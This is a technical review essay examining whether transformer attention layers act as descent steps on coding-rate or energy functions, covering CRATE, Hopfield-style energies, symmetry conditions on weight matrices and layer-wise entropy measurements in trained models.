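The first-order term, $\tfrac12 m$, produces the part of the step that shrinks the tokens, which appears in the derivation as the factor $1-\kappa\gamma$ on the old representations. The second-order term, $-\tfrac14 m^2$, produces the attention part. The final architecture replaces $1-\kappa\gamma$ with 1, which drops the first-order term. The remaining step descends on $-\tfrac14 m^2$ alone, so $m$ and $R^c$ both increase.

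A single token with one coordinate, $z = 0.5$, shows this. With $\gamma = 1$ we have $m = z^2$, and the coding rate is $\tfrac12\ln(1+z^2)$. Its gradient is $z/(1+z^2) = 0.4$, so a descent step of size 0.1 moves the token to 0.46. The gradient of the second-order term alone is $-z^3 = -0.125$, so a descent step of the same size on that term moves the token outwards, to 0.5125. Adding the softmax makes the error larger, because the attention weight for a single token is always 1. The layer then adds a tenth of the token to itself, which moves it to 0.55.

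| Step of size 0.1 | New token | Coding rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.112 |
| Exact gradient | 0.46 | 0.096 |
| Both terms of the series | 0.4625 | 0.097 |
| Second-order term only | 0.5125 | 0.117 |
| Second-order term only, with softmax | 0.55 | 0.132 |

Keeping both terms works here because $m$ is only 0.25. When $m$ exceeds 1, as it did for the four spread-out tokens earlier, the truncated series pushes tokens outwards.

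Hu and colleagues then tested the step without sparse coding. They passed 196 random tokens of width 384 through 12 attention layers, each with six random subspaces, and computed $R^c$ before and after every layer using the same subspaces. $R^c$ rose at every layer. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with other versions of the step. The exact gradient lowered $R^c$, as it should, but the version with both terms of the series raised it. Restoring the missing term therefore isn't enough to fix the derivation when the tokens are large.

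The coding rate depends on the length of the tokens as well as their arrangement, a limitation of the experiment that Hu and colleagues don't discuss. If the random entries had a variance of 1, a token's dot product with itself within a subspace would average 64, while its dot products with other tokens would typically be around 8 in magnitude. The softmax would then give nearly all the weight to the token itself, and each layer would double every token. That would raise $R^c$ but leave the arrangement of the tokens almost unchanged.

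Working networks normalise the tokens before each step, and this can reverse the result. For example, two tokens at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with the whole plane as the only subspace and $\gamma = 1$, have a coding rate of 1 bit. An attention step with a residual coefficient of 1 moves them to $(1.73, 0.27)$ and $(0.27, 1.73)$ and raises the rate to 1.99 bits. Rescaling both tokens to length 1 then lowers it to 0.98 bits, slightly below where it started. The attention step lengthens the tokens but reduces the angle between them. Hu and colleagues are right that the step doesn't descend the coding rate, but it may still compress the tokens relative to their size.

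### Does following the derivation more closely help?

To test whether the sign matters in practice, Hu and colleagues trained several versions of CRATE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CRATE-C (for "conceptual") uses the derived output matrix. CRATE-N (for "negative") subtracts the attention term instead of adding it, so the step lowers $R^c$. CRATE-T transposes the output matrix, a change with no basis in the derivation. They also tried a fixed random output matrix and the identity matrix, which leaves the heads' outputs unchanged.

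| Version | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C (derived matrix) | 3.94 | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| Fixed random matrix | 3.94 | 80.73% | not reported |
| CRATE-N (sign reversed) | 3.94 | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| Identity matrix | 3.94 | 83.18% | not reported |
| CRATE-T (transposed matrix) | 3.94 | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE (freely trained matrix) | 5.71 | 86.67% | 62.40% |

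Reversing the sign improved accuracy by 4.65 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 12 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that following the compression principle more faithfully helps. That is hard to accept because matrices with no justification in terms of compression also helped. A fixed random matrix gave most of the same improvement on CIFAR-10, and the identity and transposed matrices gave more. A simpler explanation is that the derived matrix is an unusually bad choice and almost any change to it helps. In slides presenting the work, Hu and colleagues themselves conclude that a more faithful version isn't necessarily a better model.

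### The whole objective, layer by layer

Hu and colleagues also tracked the full objective across the layers of these networks during training. They combined its three terms into one measure, $\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0 + R^c(Z) - R(Z)$ with $\lambda = 0.1$, where lower is better. In networks with random starting weights, the measure fell almost steadily over the first nine of the 12 layers and then rose. This happened in CRATE and all three lettered variants, regardless of the attention term's sign.

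The fall can't result from training, because these networks were untrained. It also doesn't depend on the attention step lowering $R^c$, because CRATE-C shows the same fall. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the sparse-coding step does some of the compression when it sets negative entries to zero. This is plausible. If a token's entries are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, replacing the negative ones with zero cuts the average squared coordinate to about a third in every direction except the one in which all the entries are equal.

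The combined measure may also fall mostly because the representations become sparser, rather than because the coding rates change. With 196 tokens of width 384, a layer has 75,264 entries, so setting a tenth of them to zero lowers the measure by about 750. The tokens would have to shrink about sevenfold in every direction to lower $R^c$ by as much.

During training, the measure rose at every layer in all the networks, except the last few layers of CRATE-C. Training for classification therefore moved these networks away from the objective their layers were supposed to optimise. Hu and colleagues suggest that untrained layers compress too much and discard useful information, and that training corrects this.

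### Does the objective predict which networks generalise?

The objective could still be useful if networks that score well on it also do better on new images. Hu and colleagues tested this by training 64 networks, each either CRATE or one of its three lettered variants. The networks also varied in batch size, learning rate, width and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). They stopped training each one when its training loss reached 0.01 and recorded the generalisation gap, which is the loss on held-out images minus the loss on training images. They then compared the gap with the measure, averaged over layers.

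They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks in which the one with the lower measure also has the smaller gap, minus the share in which it has the larger gap. Among the networks of width 384 it was 0.445, which means about 72% of pairs were of the first kind. This was the highest value among the 23 measures they compared. The next highest was 0.415, for a measure based on how confidently a network separates the classes.

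At width 768 the correlation was 0.407, again the highest. But when Hu and colleagues changed one setting at a time and averaged the results, it was 0.313, lower than the 0.409 for a measure of how little the loss changes when the weights are disturbed. The correlation also depended on which setting changed. At width 384 it was 0.714 when only the variant changed and $-0.067$ when only the batch size did.

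Hu and colleagues write that a coefficient closer to one indicates a stronger causal relationship, but a rank correlation can't show causation. Suppose the 32 networks of one width fall into two equal groups, and a difference in design gives every network in one group a higher measure and a larger gap than any in the other, while the two are unrelated within each group. Of the 496 pairs of networks, 256 cross the groups, and in all of these the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap. The other pairs show no trend and cancel out. Kendall's coefficient is 0.52, higher than the observed value, even though the measure has no effect on the gap. Changing one setting at a time removes some of this confounding, but a new learning rate or variant still alters many things in a network besides the measure.

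A better test of causation is to lower the measure deliberately and see whether accuracy improves. Hu and colleagues did this by adding the measure, computed at the last layer, to the training loss.

| Version | Change on CIFAR-10 (points) | Change on CIFAR-100 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | +0.74 | +1.13 |
| CRATE-N | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| CRATE-T | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| CRATE | +0.12 | +0.12 |

All the changes are positive, but CRATE classified only 12 more images out of 10,000 correctly on CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by trying five values. The results also depended on which layer they penalised. Penalising the second layer instead of the last raised CRATE's accuracy by 0.36 points, but penalising a randomly chosen layer at each step lowered it by 1.31 points and also made the other three variants worse. If lowering the objective generally improved performance,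 the choice of layer shouldn't matter this much.

### Can both sets of measurements be right?

Yu and colleagues report that CRATE's layers compress better after training, while Hu and colleagues report that training makes the objective worse. They disagree partly because Yu and colleagues looked mainly at how steeply their two quantities fell from one layer to the next, whereas Hu and colleagues' finding is about the level of the combined measure at a given layer. Training could raise that measure at every layer and still make it fall more steeply between layers.

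The missing $R(Z)$ term could also explain part of the difference between the two results. If training lowered $R^c$ by 50 and $R(Z)$ by 80, Yu and colleagues would record an improvement, while Hu and colleagues would record a rise of 30 in their measure. One group also used ImageNet, while the other used much smaller images.

The rise in the attention-only experiment is also compatible with the fall in trained networks, because the full network has sparse-coding steps that can undo the rise and normalisation that removes the growth in length. Its freely trained output matrix can also reverse the sign of the attention term where that helps. To find out what attention contributes, researchers would need to compute $R^c$ immediately before and after each attention step in a trained network, using the same subspaces and rescaling the tokens to the same length. Neither group's measurements on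 trained networks isolate attention in this way. They support the claim that CRATE's layers can jointly produce more compact and sparser representations, but not that attention does the compressing.

### Do the later derivations avoid the problem?

Wang and colleagues' theorem about their attention-only network avoids the issue of token length because it concerns the signal-to-noise ratio, which doesn't change when the tokens are rescaled. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the coding rate falls.

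The token statistics transformer deals with the sign problem more directly because it doesn't use a truncated series. Zhou and Yang show that a small enough step always lowers its upper bound on the coding rate if the subspaces and the assignment of tokens to heads stay fixed. They also warn that lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the coding rate itself. In the earlier example of two correlated coordinates, the bound was 1 bit and the true rate was 0.87 bits. If both average squares fell from 1 to 0.95 and the correlation disappeared, the bound would fall to 0.96 bits, but the true rate would rise to the same value.

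With a single head that includes every token, the layer can't cause such a rise. A small step multiplies each coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1 that is the same for all tokens, which never increases the coding rate. With several heads, the factor depends on how strongly each token belongs to each head, so this argument no longer applies. The independent output matrix in the practical version could also reverse the sign of the step, as CRATE's can. Zhou and Yang compare accuracy, perplexity and running time in their experiments, and recommend that future comparisons also report the gap between the bound and the true coding rate.

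## When is an attention layer a downhill step on an energy function?

CRATE's attention step can raise the coding rate, but it may lower some other function of the tokens. The energy account of attention comes from Hopfield networks, a model of memory that John Hopfield published in 1982. A Hopfield network stores patterns as low points of an energy function, so a damaged pattern moves downhill towards the stored pattern it most resembles.

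### Attention as a memory lookup

Hopfield's patterns were binary. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended later versions of his network to vectors with continuous entries. Write $\xi$ for the query and $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ for the stored patterns. Leaving out two constants, their energy is

$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j}\exp(\beta\, x_j\cdot\xi) + \tfrac12\lVert\xi\rVert^2.$$

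The first term, the negative of a log-sum-exp function, is low when the query matches at least one pattern well. The second term stops the query from growing without limit. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the best match dominates the others. The network updates the query with

$$\xi \leftarrow \sum_j p_j x_j, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\, x_1\cdot\xi, \ldots, \beta\, x_N\cdot\xi).$$

This is the attention formula, with $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$ and the stored patterns acting as both keys and values.

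The update never raises the energy. The first term is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent. Replacing it with its tangent at the current query gives a bowl-shaped function that equals the energy at that query and is at least as high everywhere else. The update moves the query to the lowest point of the bowl, which is the weighted average $\sum_j p_j x_j$, so the energy can't increase.

With the query $(1,0)$, the stored patterns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $\beta = 1$, the dot products are 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The query moves to $(0.73, 0.27)$, and the energy falls from about $-0.81$ to $-0.92$. Further updates converge to $(0.5, 0.5)$, the average of the two patterns. With $\beta = 8$, the network can separate the patterns. A query of $(0.6, 0.4)$ moves to $(0.83, 0.17)$ and then settles almost exactly on the first pattern.

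The gradient of this energy is $\xi - \sum_j p_j x_j$, so the update is also a gradient step of size 1. Alswaidan and Varner (2026) use this fact in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* to generate new samples from stored ones. They also write that every attention head implicitly minimises the energy, but this is too strong, because attention matches the update only when the keys and values are equal, and a standard head has a separate value matrix. Ramsauer and colleagues apply the value matrix after the update, so the energy describes how the head computes its average but not how the value matrix then transforms it.

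A residual connection can also make the update raise the energy. If we add the average to the old query instead of replacing it, the query in the first example moves to $(1.73, 0.27)$ and the energy rises to $-0.41$. The same update lowers the energy if we drop the term $\tfrac12\lVert\xi\rVert^2$, since the remaining log-sum-exp term falls from $-1.31$ to $-1.94$. But this new energy has no minimum, because making a token's vector longer can lower it indefinitely. Something else, such as normalisation, has to limit the vector's length.

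A related result applies to every softmax layer. Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, prove that for fixed scores $s_j$, the softmax weights are the only minimiser of

$$-\sum_j a_j s_j + \tau\sum_j a_j\log a_j$$

among positive weights that add up to one. The first term favours high scores, and the second, scaled by $\tau$, favours spreading the weights out. In the example above, with $\tau = 1$, equal weights give $-1.19$, putting all the weight on the first pattern gives $-1$, and the softmax weights give $-1.31$. The result needs no condition on the query, key or value matrices. However, the variables here are the attention weights, and the tokens stay fixed, so we can't conclude that the layer moves the tokens downhill.

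### When all the tokens move

In a Hopfield network, the stored patterns stay still while the query moves. In self-attention, every token supplies both a query and a key, and all the tokens change in the same layer. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, worked out what a joint energy for all the tokens requires. With one head, their attention energy is

$$E = -\frac1\beta\sum_i\log\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(\beta\, q_i\cdot k_j).$$

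Token $i$ affects this sum through its own query and also through its key, which the other tokens attend to. The downhill direction for token $i$ therefore has two parts:

$$\sum_{j\neq i} a_{ij}\, W_Q^\top k_j \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} a_{ji}\, W_K^\top q_j.$$

The first part is ordinary attention with a particular choice of values. The second part, which ordinary attention leaves out, pulls the token towards the queries of the tokens that attend to it.

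Leaving out the second part can make a large difference. Suppose two tokens attend only to each other, the query matrix leaves vectors unchanged, and the key matrix rotates them by 90 degrees. The two parts then cancel exactly, and the energy is zero wherever the tokens are. Ordinary attention computes only the first part, so it keeps moving both tokens even though the energy has no slope.

The Energy Transformer, by Hoover and colleagues, includes both parts. It has no separate value matrix, and it replaces the MLP with a second Hopfield-style module whose output matrix is the transpose of its input matrix. Both modules act at the same time, and the network applies one block repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. The tokens then descend a single energy function towards a resting state. To demonstrate this, they hid half the patches of each image and used the network to fill them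 in over 12 steps.

### Combining attention with the MLP

Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022) tried to stay closer to the standard layer in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*. They identified four obstacles: tokens interact, attention and the MLP are different operations, the MLP contains a nonlinear function, and the learned matrices are not symmetric. They made progress on the first three.

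For interactions between tokens, they use an energy based on distance,

$$E_1 = -\sum_{i,j}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right) + \tfrac12\sum_i\lVert y_i\rVert^2,$$

which is low when the tokens are close to one another and to the origin. The distance from $i$ to $j$ equals the distance from $j$ to $i$, so the two parts of the gradient merge into one. After some rescaling, the update replaces each token with a weighted average of the tokens, where the weight on token $j$ is proportional to $\exp(y_i\cdot y_j - \tfrac12\lVert y_j\rVert^2)$. If all the tokens have the same length, the extra term cancels and the weights are the usual softmax. A smaller step keeps part of the old token, which gives a form of residual connection.

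According to Yang and colleagues' theorem, this update never raises $E_1$, but the printed formula contains an error. The gradient step they describe removes a token's own contribution from the weighted sum, while the formula keeps it. As a result, the theorem fails for some tokens of unequal length. For example, three one-dimensional tokens at 30, 30 and 29 move to 29.77, 29.77 and 29.55, which raises the energy by about 0.66. When the tokens have equal lengths, the energy still never rises, because an average of such vectors can't be longer than they are. This is the case that gives ordinary softmax attention.

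The second obstacle is that attention and the MLP would each descend a different function, and alternating between two functions doesn't always lower their sum. Suppose the functions are $\tfrac12(y-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(y+1)^2$, whose sum is lowest at $y = 0$. From $y = 4$, a gradient step of size 0.5 on each function in turn leads to 0.75, and the sum falls from 17 to 1.56. From $y = 0$, the same two steps lead to $-0.25$, and the sum rises from 1 to 1.06. Yang and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved convex functions and small enough steps, the sum falls while the tokens are far from the optimum but may fluctuate once they are near it. They handle the nonlinear function by treating the removal of negative entries as a constraint on the tokens, which adds another condition for descent.

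They then built 12-layer transformers with symmetric weights and measured the energy on 200 test examples from each of two collections of film reviews. The average energy fell at every layer, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps.

This derivation still doesn't cover asymmetric weights. The product of its query and key matrices has the symmetric form $W_aW_a^\top$, so tokens can only match by similarity, as in CRATE. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that a network with symmetric weights can imitate one with asymmetric weights if its vectors have more entries. That result concerns what a larger network could compute and doesn't provide an energy for the original network.

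### The interaction energy

Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026), in *YuriiFormer*, start from a simpler joint function,

$$\mathcal{E}(X) = \sum_{i,j}\exp(x_i\cdot x_j),$$

which is large when tokens point in similar directions. Its ordinary gradient with respect to token $i$ is $2\sum_j \exp(x_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j$. Softmax attention with all its matrices equal to the identity gives the same direction for each token, but divides by the total $Z_i = \sum_j\exp(x_i\cdot x_j)$. Tokens with large totals therefore move less than the ordinary gradient would require.

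The match becomes exact, apart from a constant factor, if we change how we measure distance. The direction of steepest increase depends on the metric, which is the rule for how much each movement counts. If we count the movement of token $i$ in proportion to $Z_i$, its gradient is divided by $Z_i$, as in the softmax. A small step along the gradient still raises the function, as it does under any valid metric. Attention with identity matrices therefore climbs $\mathcal{E}$, or equivalently descends $-\mathcal{E}$, and draws the tokens into clusters.

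The learned matrices weaken this result. Zimin and colleagues let the value matrix multiply the gradient. If that matrix reverses every vector, the step lowers the energy instead of raising it. If it reverses only some directions, the step can raise or lower the energy, depending on the tokens, so they don't claim that transformers consistently raise or lower one fixed energy. They also describe the query and key matrices as a change of coordinates, but that would require applying the same matrix to both tokens, which a standard head doesn't do. Bethencourt de León and Holm report that a related derivation by Burger and colleagues, for normalised tokens, also needs symmetry and compatibility conditions on the matrices.

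Zimin and colleagues treat the MLP as a step on a second function, which acts on each token separately. A transformer block then alternates between steps on the two functions, much as in Yang and colleagues' analysis. Zimin and colleagues used this interpretation to design a transformer that carries momentum from layer to layer, an idea borrowed from faster versions of gradient descent.

### An energy for one token at a time

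Another way to handle the missing part of the gradient is to give up the joint energy. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, a May 2026 paper from Microsoft, give each token its own energy and hold all the layer's inputs fixed while that token moves. Write $h_j$ for the input representation of token $j$, and $x$ for the movable copy of token $i$, which starts at $h_i$. For one head, the energy is

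$$\epsilon_i(x) = -\tau\log\sum_{j\le i}\exp\!\left(\frac{x\cdot W_Q^\top W_K h_j}{\tau}\right).$$

The sum runs only over tokens up to $i$, which builds in the causal mask. A gradient step of size 1 gives

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_Q^\top\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, W_K h_j.$$

With $\tau = \sqrt{d_k}$, this is a standard attention head whose value matrix equals its key matrix and whose output matrix is the transpose of its query matrix. (Xu and colleagues write the transpose of the output matrix, so in their notation the query and output matrices are equal.) Constraining matrices in this way is called weight tying. With several heads, the total energy is the sum of the heads' energies, and the same matrices must be tied in each head. A similar derivation covers the gated MLPs of recent language models if two of their three matrices are tied.

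*Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer* (Ren, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) derives softmax attention from nearly the same energy and makes clear that only the products of the matrices matter. The layer exactly matches a downhill step on the energy if $W_OW_V$ is a positive multiple of $W_Q^\top W_K$, even when the individual matrices differ.

We can see the difference in the earlier example, where the tokens are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and only the query matrix changes the vectors. Token 2 starts with an energy of $-2.31$.

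| Output matrix | New position of token 2 | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the query matrix | (0.39, 2.61) | −5.28 |
| Identity, as in the original example | (0.80, 1.20) | −3.03 |
| Identity with the sign reversed | (−0.80, 0.80) | −1.75 |

Only the tied layer takes a gradient step, although the original layer also lowers the energy. The layer with the reversed sign raises it. The example also suggests that a tied head can only write information that strengthens the match it has just made. The original layer copies most of token 1's vector into token 2, whereas the tied layer mostly adds to the coordinate that token 2's query already used to match token 1.

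Because this energy is concave, a gradient step of any size lowers it. CRATE satisfies both ties when it uses its derived output matrix, so its attention step always lowers this energy for each token, even when it raises the coding rate.

The guarantee also depends on holding the inputs fixed. But each layer updates all the tokens at once, so each token lowers an energy defined by the others' previous positions. Ren and colleagues justify treating the inputs as fixed by noting that a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and doesn't change them while it processes a new token. This is correct within one layer, but the next layer has its own stored keys and values, and therefore a different energy.

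### Position encodings and normalisation

Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position. This makes the score depend on how far apart the tokens are. It also means that the layer's update no longer matches a gradient step on Xu and colleagues' energy, because the correct gradient would contain values rotated by the same relative angle, and standard models don't rotate their values.

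Suppose a tied head has identity matrices and the relative rotation between two tokens is 90 degrees. The query is then compared with $(0,1)$ instead of the key $(1,0)$. A gradient step would add a multiple of $(0,1)$ to the token, but the standard layer adds a multiple of $(1,0)$, which doesn't improve the match. Rotating the values as well would restore the gradient, but each value would then depend on which token was attending to it, which takes much more memory. Xu and colleagues instead use ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens from the score. The penalty doesn't depend on the token's vector, so the gradient keeps its form.

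Normalisation causes a different mismatch. In most current models, attention takes the normalised vector as input but adds its output to the original one. If the energy is a function of the normalised vector $g$, its gradient with respect to the original vector $x$ includes an extra factor, the matrix of derivatives $\partial g/\partial x$. The layer leaves this factor out, so its update isn't a gradient step on that energy.

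Hoover and colleagues show that such an update can still go downhill. If $x$ moves in the direction $-\partial E/\partial g$, the energy changes at the rate

$$-\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial g}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial g}.$$

For the normalisation they use, $\partial g/\partial x$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so this rate is never positive. Normalising removes the part of the step that would only change the token's length, leaving the part that turns it in a downhill direction. The result describes continuous movement, so real steps must be small enough to avoid raising the energy. It also relies on a single learned scale for the whole vector. Standard layer normalisation learns a separate scale for each entry, so $\partial g/\partial x$ is generally not symmetric and the guarantee can fail.

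### The symmetry condition

All these constraints are related to a fact from calculus. Suppose a layer moves its input from $x$ to $x + F(x)$, where $F$ is smooth. The Jacobian of $F$ is the table of derivatives whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the rate at which the movement of coordinate $a$ changes as coordinate $b$ changes. If $F$ is minus the gradient of an energy, each entry is minus a second derivative of that energy. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the Jacobian is symmetric at every point.

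A rotation in the plane fails this test. Let $F(x,y) = (-y, x)$, which points at right angles to the position and carries a point anticlockwise around the origin. Its Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is not symmetric. We can also see directly that no energy fits. A point that follows $F$ goes round a circle and returns to its starting position. If it had moved downhill the whole way, its energy would have to be lower than when it started, but it is back at the same place.

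For one attention head acting on one token, with all the keys and values held fixed, the Jacobian is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\, W_OW_V\, C\,\left(W_Q^\top W_K\right)^{\!\top},$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the input tokens, weighted by attention. This has to be symmetric for every possible set of tokens, which requires $W_OW_V$ to be a multiple of $W_Q^\top W_K$ (unless the head is so restricted that it can only read or write along a single direction). Ren and colleagues' condition is therefore not just a convenient choice. An ordinary head that doesn't meet it isn't taking a gradient step on any energy of this token, although several heads together might if their asymmetries cancelled.

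With a causal mask, token 2's movement can depend on where token 1 is, but token 1's movement can't depend on token 2. A causal attention layer in which tokens interact therefore has an asymmetric Jacobian. It can't be an ordinary gradient step on a joint energy for all the tokens, because the Jacobian of such a step is symmetric. Xu and colleagues' separate energies avoid this problem, but they leave no single function that the whole layer lowers.

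An update with an asymmetric Jacobian can still lower an energy function, even though it doesn't follow the function's gradient. For example, adding a pull towards the origin to the rotation gives $F(x,y) = (-x-y,\; x-y)$. Its Jacobian is still asymmetric, but a point that follows $F$ spirals inwards, so the point's squared distance from the origin always falls. With a step of size 0.1, the point $(1,0)$ moves to $(0.9, 0.1)$ and its distance from the origin drops to 0.91. The original two-token layer and the normalised update also lower the energy, although their movements aren't gradients.

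This leeway makes the account easier to satisfy but less informative. If the representations in a stack of layers never return to an earlier state, we can always define a function that counts the layers remaining. Every layer lowers this function, but we learn nothing about attention from it.

### One energy or a new one in every layer

The Energy Transformer uses the same energy function at every step, so we can compare the energy after three steps with the energy after nine. Running the block for longer should lower the energy further or leave it unchanged. In a standard transformer, as in CRATE, the matrices change from layer to layer, so the function does too, even if every layer meets the conditions above.

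When every layer lowers an energy, the representations still may not converge and later layers may not improve on earlier ones, because different layers can lower different energies. Suppose odd layers lower $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and even layers lower $\tfrac12(x+1)^2$, each with a gradient step of size 1. The first layer moves $x$ to 1, the second moves it to $-1$, and $x$ keeps alternating between the two, although each layer brings its own energy to zero.

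Calling a layer a downhill step hardly constrains it if the energy function can be different for each input. If the layer moves a token $x$ by any nonzero vector $v$, the function $-v\cdot x$ decreases. The claim constrains the layer only when one formula for the energy has to work for all its inputs, and it is much more restrictive when the same function has to work for all the layers.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework implies the same weights in every layer. They note that a network with shared weights can simulate a finite stack of different layers, but this result, too, is about a constructed network rather than the original one. Ren and colleagues suggest that the optimisation view fits looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, more naturally than ordinary stacks. Even a network designed to descend one energy may not do so after training. Porras-Valenzuela,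 Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* that nothing guarantees the learned weights will satisfy the conditions for descent.

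## Do ordinary trained transformers behave as the compression and energy accounts say?

Researchers can check whether ordinary transformers meet the conditions for compression or energy descent by comparing the weight matrices of published models, or by running text through a model and tracking how its token representations change from layer to layer.

### Symmetry of the query and key matrices

CRATE and the joint energies of Yang and colleagues and of Zimin and colleagues all rely on a symmetric query-key product, $W_Q^\top W_K$. The energy for a single token requires only that $W_OW_V$ be a positive multiple of $W_Q^\top W_K$, which need not be symmetric.

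Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured the symmetry of dozens of pretrained models. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and the squared sizes of the two parts add up to the squared size of the matrix. The symmetry score is the symmetric part's share of that total minus the antisymmetric part's share. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix, $-1$ for an antisymmetric one such as the 90-degree rotation, and close to 0 for a large random matrix.

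| Model | Type | Median score across layers |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xlarge | Encoder | 0.59 |
| BERT-base | Encoder | 0.51 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 0.15 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Decoder | 0.12 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Decoder | 0.00 |

Encoders read text in both directions and learn to fill in hidden words. Decoders, which include most current language models, use a causal mask and learn to predict the next token. BERT-base's score means that the symmetric part has about 75% of the squared size. However, the formula in the paper has an extra factor of 2 that contradicts its stated range of $-1$ to 1. If the published scores include that factor, the share is about 63%. Either way, no model in the table is close to exactly symmetric, and LLaMA3-8B is no more symmetric than a random matrix.

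Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head, may partly explain the lowest scores. LLaMA3, Mistral-7B (0.00) and the largest LLaMA2 model (0.02) all use it, while LLaMA2-7B doesn't. But GPT-2 doesn't use it either, and still scores far below BERT-base.

Saponati and colleagues derived the difference between encoders and decoders from how they are trained. When a model learns to predict token $i$ with help from token $j$, the update to the query-key product includes a multiple of $x_ix_j^\top$. Predicting $j$ with help from $i$ adds a multiple of the transpose, $x_jx_i^\top$. If the two coefficients are similar, the sum of these terms is nearly symmetric. A decoder only learns to predict later tokens from earlier ones, so each pair contributes only one of the two terms. An encoder gets both terms for only some pairs, because it typically learns to predict just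 the 15–30% of tokens that are hidden.

To test this, they trained 12-layer models in both modes. The scores started near zero, and the encoders became more symmetric than the decoders, as predicted. Some of the decoders' middle layers became strongly antisymmetric. This confirms a prediction about training objectives that didn't come from the energy account.

They also trained encoders whose query and key matrices started out equal, so the product of the two was exactly symmetric at first. Training reduced the symmetry, but these models stayed more symmetric than those with independent starting matrices. The symmetric start often helped. A 12-layer encoder trained on Wikipedia reached the ordinary model's final loss in 20% fewer epochs, but one trained on a smaller set of online comments gained nothing.

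### Do the value and output matrices match?

The best available evidence on the other condition comes from *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (Trockman and Kolter, 2023), which examined a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet in order to design better starting weights. The model's query-key products tended to have positive diagonal entries, while its value-output products had noticeably negative ones. The paper also describes a case in which both signs were often reversed.

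Neither pattern fits an exact energy step, because multiplying a matrix by a positive number can't change the sign of its entries. Opposite signs suggest, if anything, that the layer moves tokens uphill on the one-token energy. But Trockman and Kolter combined the value and output matrices of all the heads in a layer, so individual heads could still meet the condition. A proper test would compare the two products head by head, which would be easy with published weights, but no one appears to have reported one.

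### Entropy from layer to layer

The compression account is harder to test on ordinary transformers. The compression term $R^c$ depends on the subspaces, which CRATE defines with the matrix that serves as query, key and value. A standard head has a separate matrix for each of these, and each could define a different subspace. Hu and colleagues therefore note that sparse rate reduction is "not properly defined" for standard transformers, so the measurements on CRATE can't be repeated on them directly.

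Researchers instead use measures that depend only on the tokens. One is matrix-based entropy. Let $p_j$ be the share of the tokens' total squared length that lies along direction $j$, using the perpendicular directions along which their coordinates are uncorrelated. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j.$$

Tokens spread evenly over eight directions have an entropy of 3 bits, while tokens on a single line through the origin have an entropy of zero. Unlike the coding rate, the entropy doesn't change if we double the length of every token.

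Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured the entropy of the tokens within each prompt. In Pythia-410M, a decoder, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then rose again. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. AIM, an image model that predicts patches in sequence, also had a dip, which suggests the cause is next-token prediction rather than anything particular to text.

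The later *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) also reports compression to a bottleneck followed by re-expansion, measured by effective rank, which estimates how many directions the tokens vary along. Compression in decoders is therefore neither steady nor permanent, whereas entropy should keep falling until the last layer if every layer were a step of one compression procedure.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 262,144 sentences to estimate how much information the representation at a given position carries. In Llama 3.2-1B, the estimate increased with depth. This doesn't contradict the dip, because the estimate is based on tokens from different texts, while Skean and colleagues compared tokens within one text. A token's representation can carry more information about its context even as the representations of a prompt's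 tokens become concentrated along fewer directions.

### How one token causes the dip

Skean and colleagues left the cause of the dip open. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced it mainly to a single token, the marker that many models place at the beginning of a text. In the middle layers, its vector can become a thousand or more times longer than before. If its squared length is $M$ and the total squared length of the other tokens is $R$, at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total lies along one direction, so the entropy has to be low. If the marker has length 1,000 and each of 100 other tokens has length 1, that share is 99.99%.

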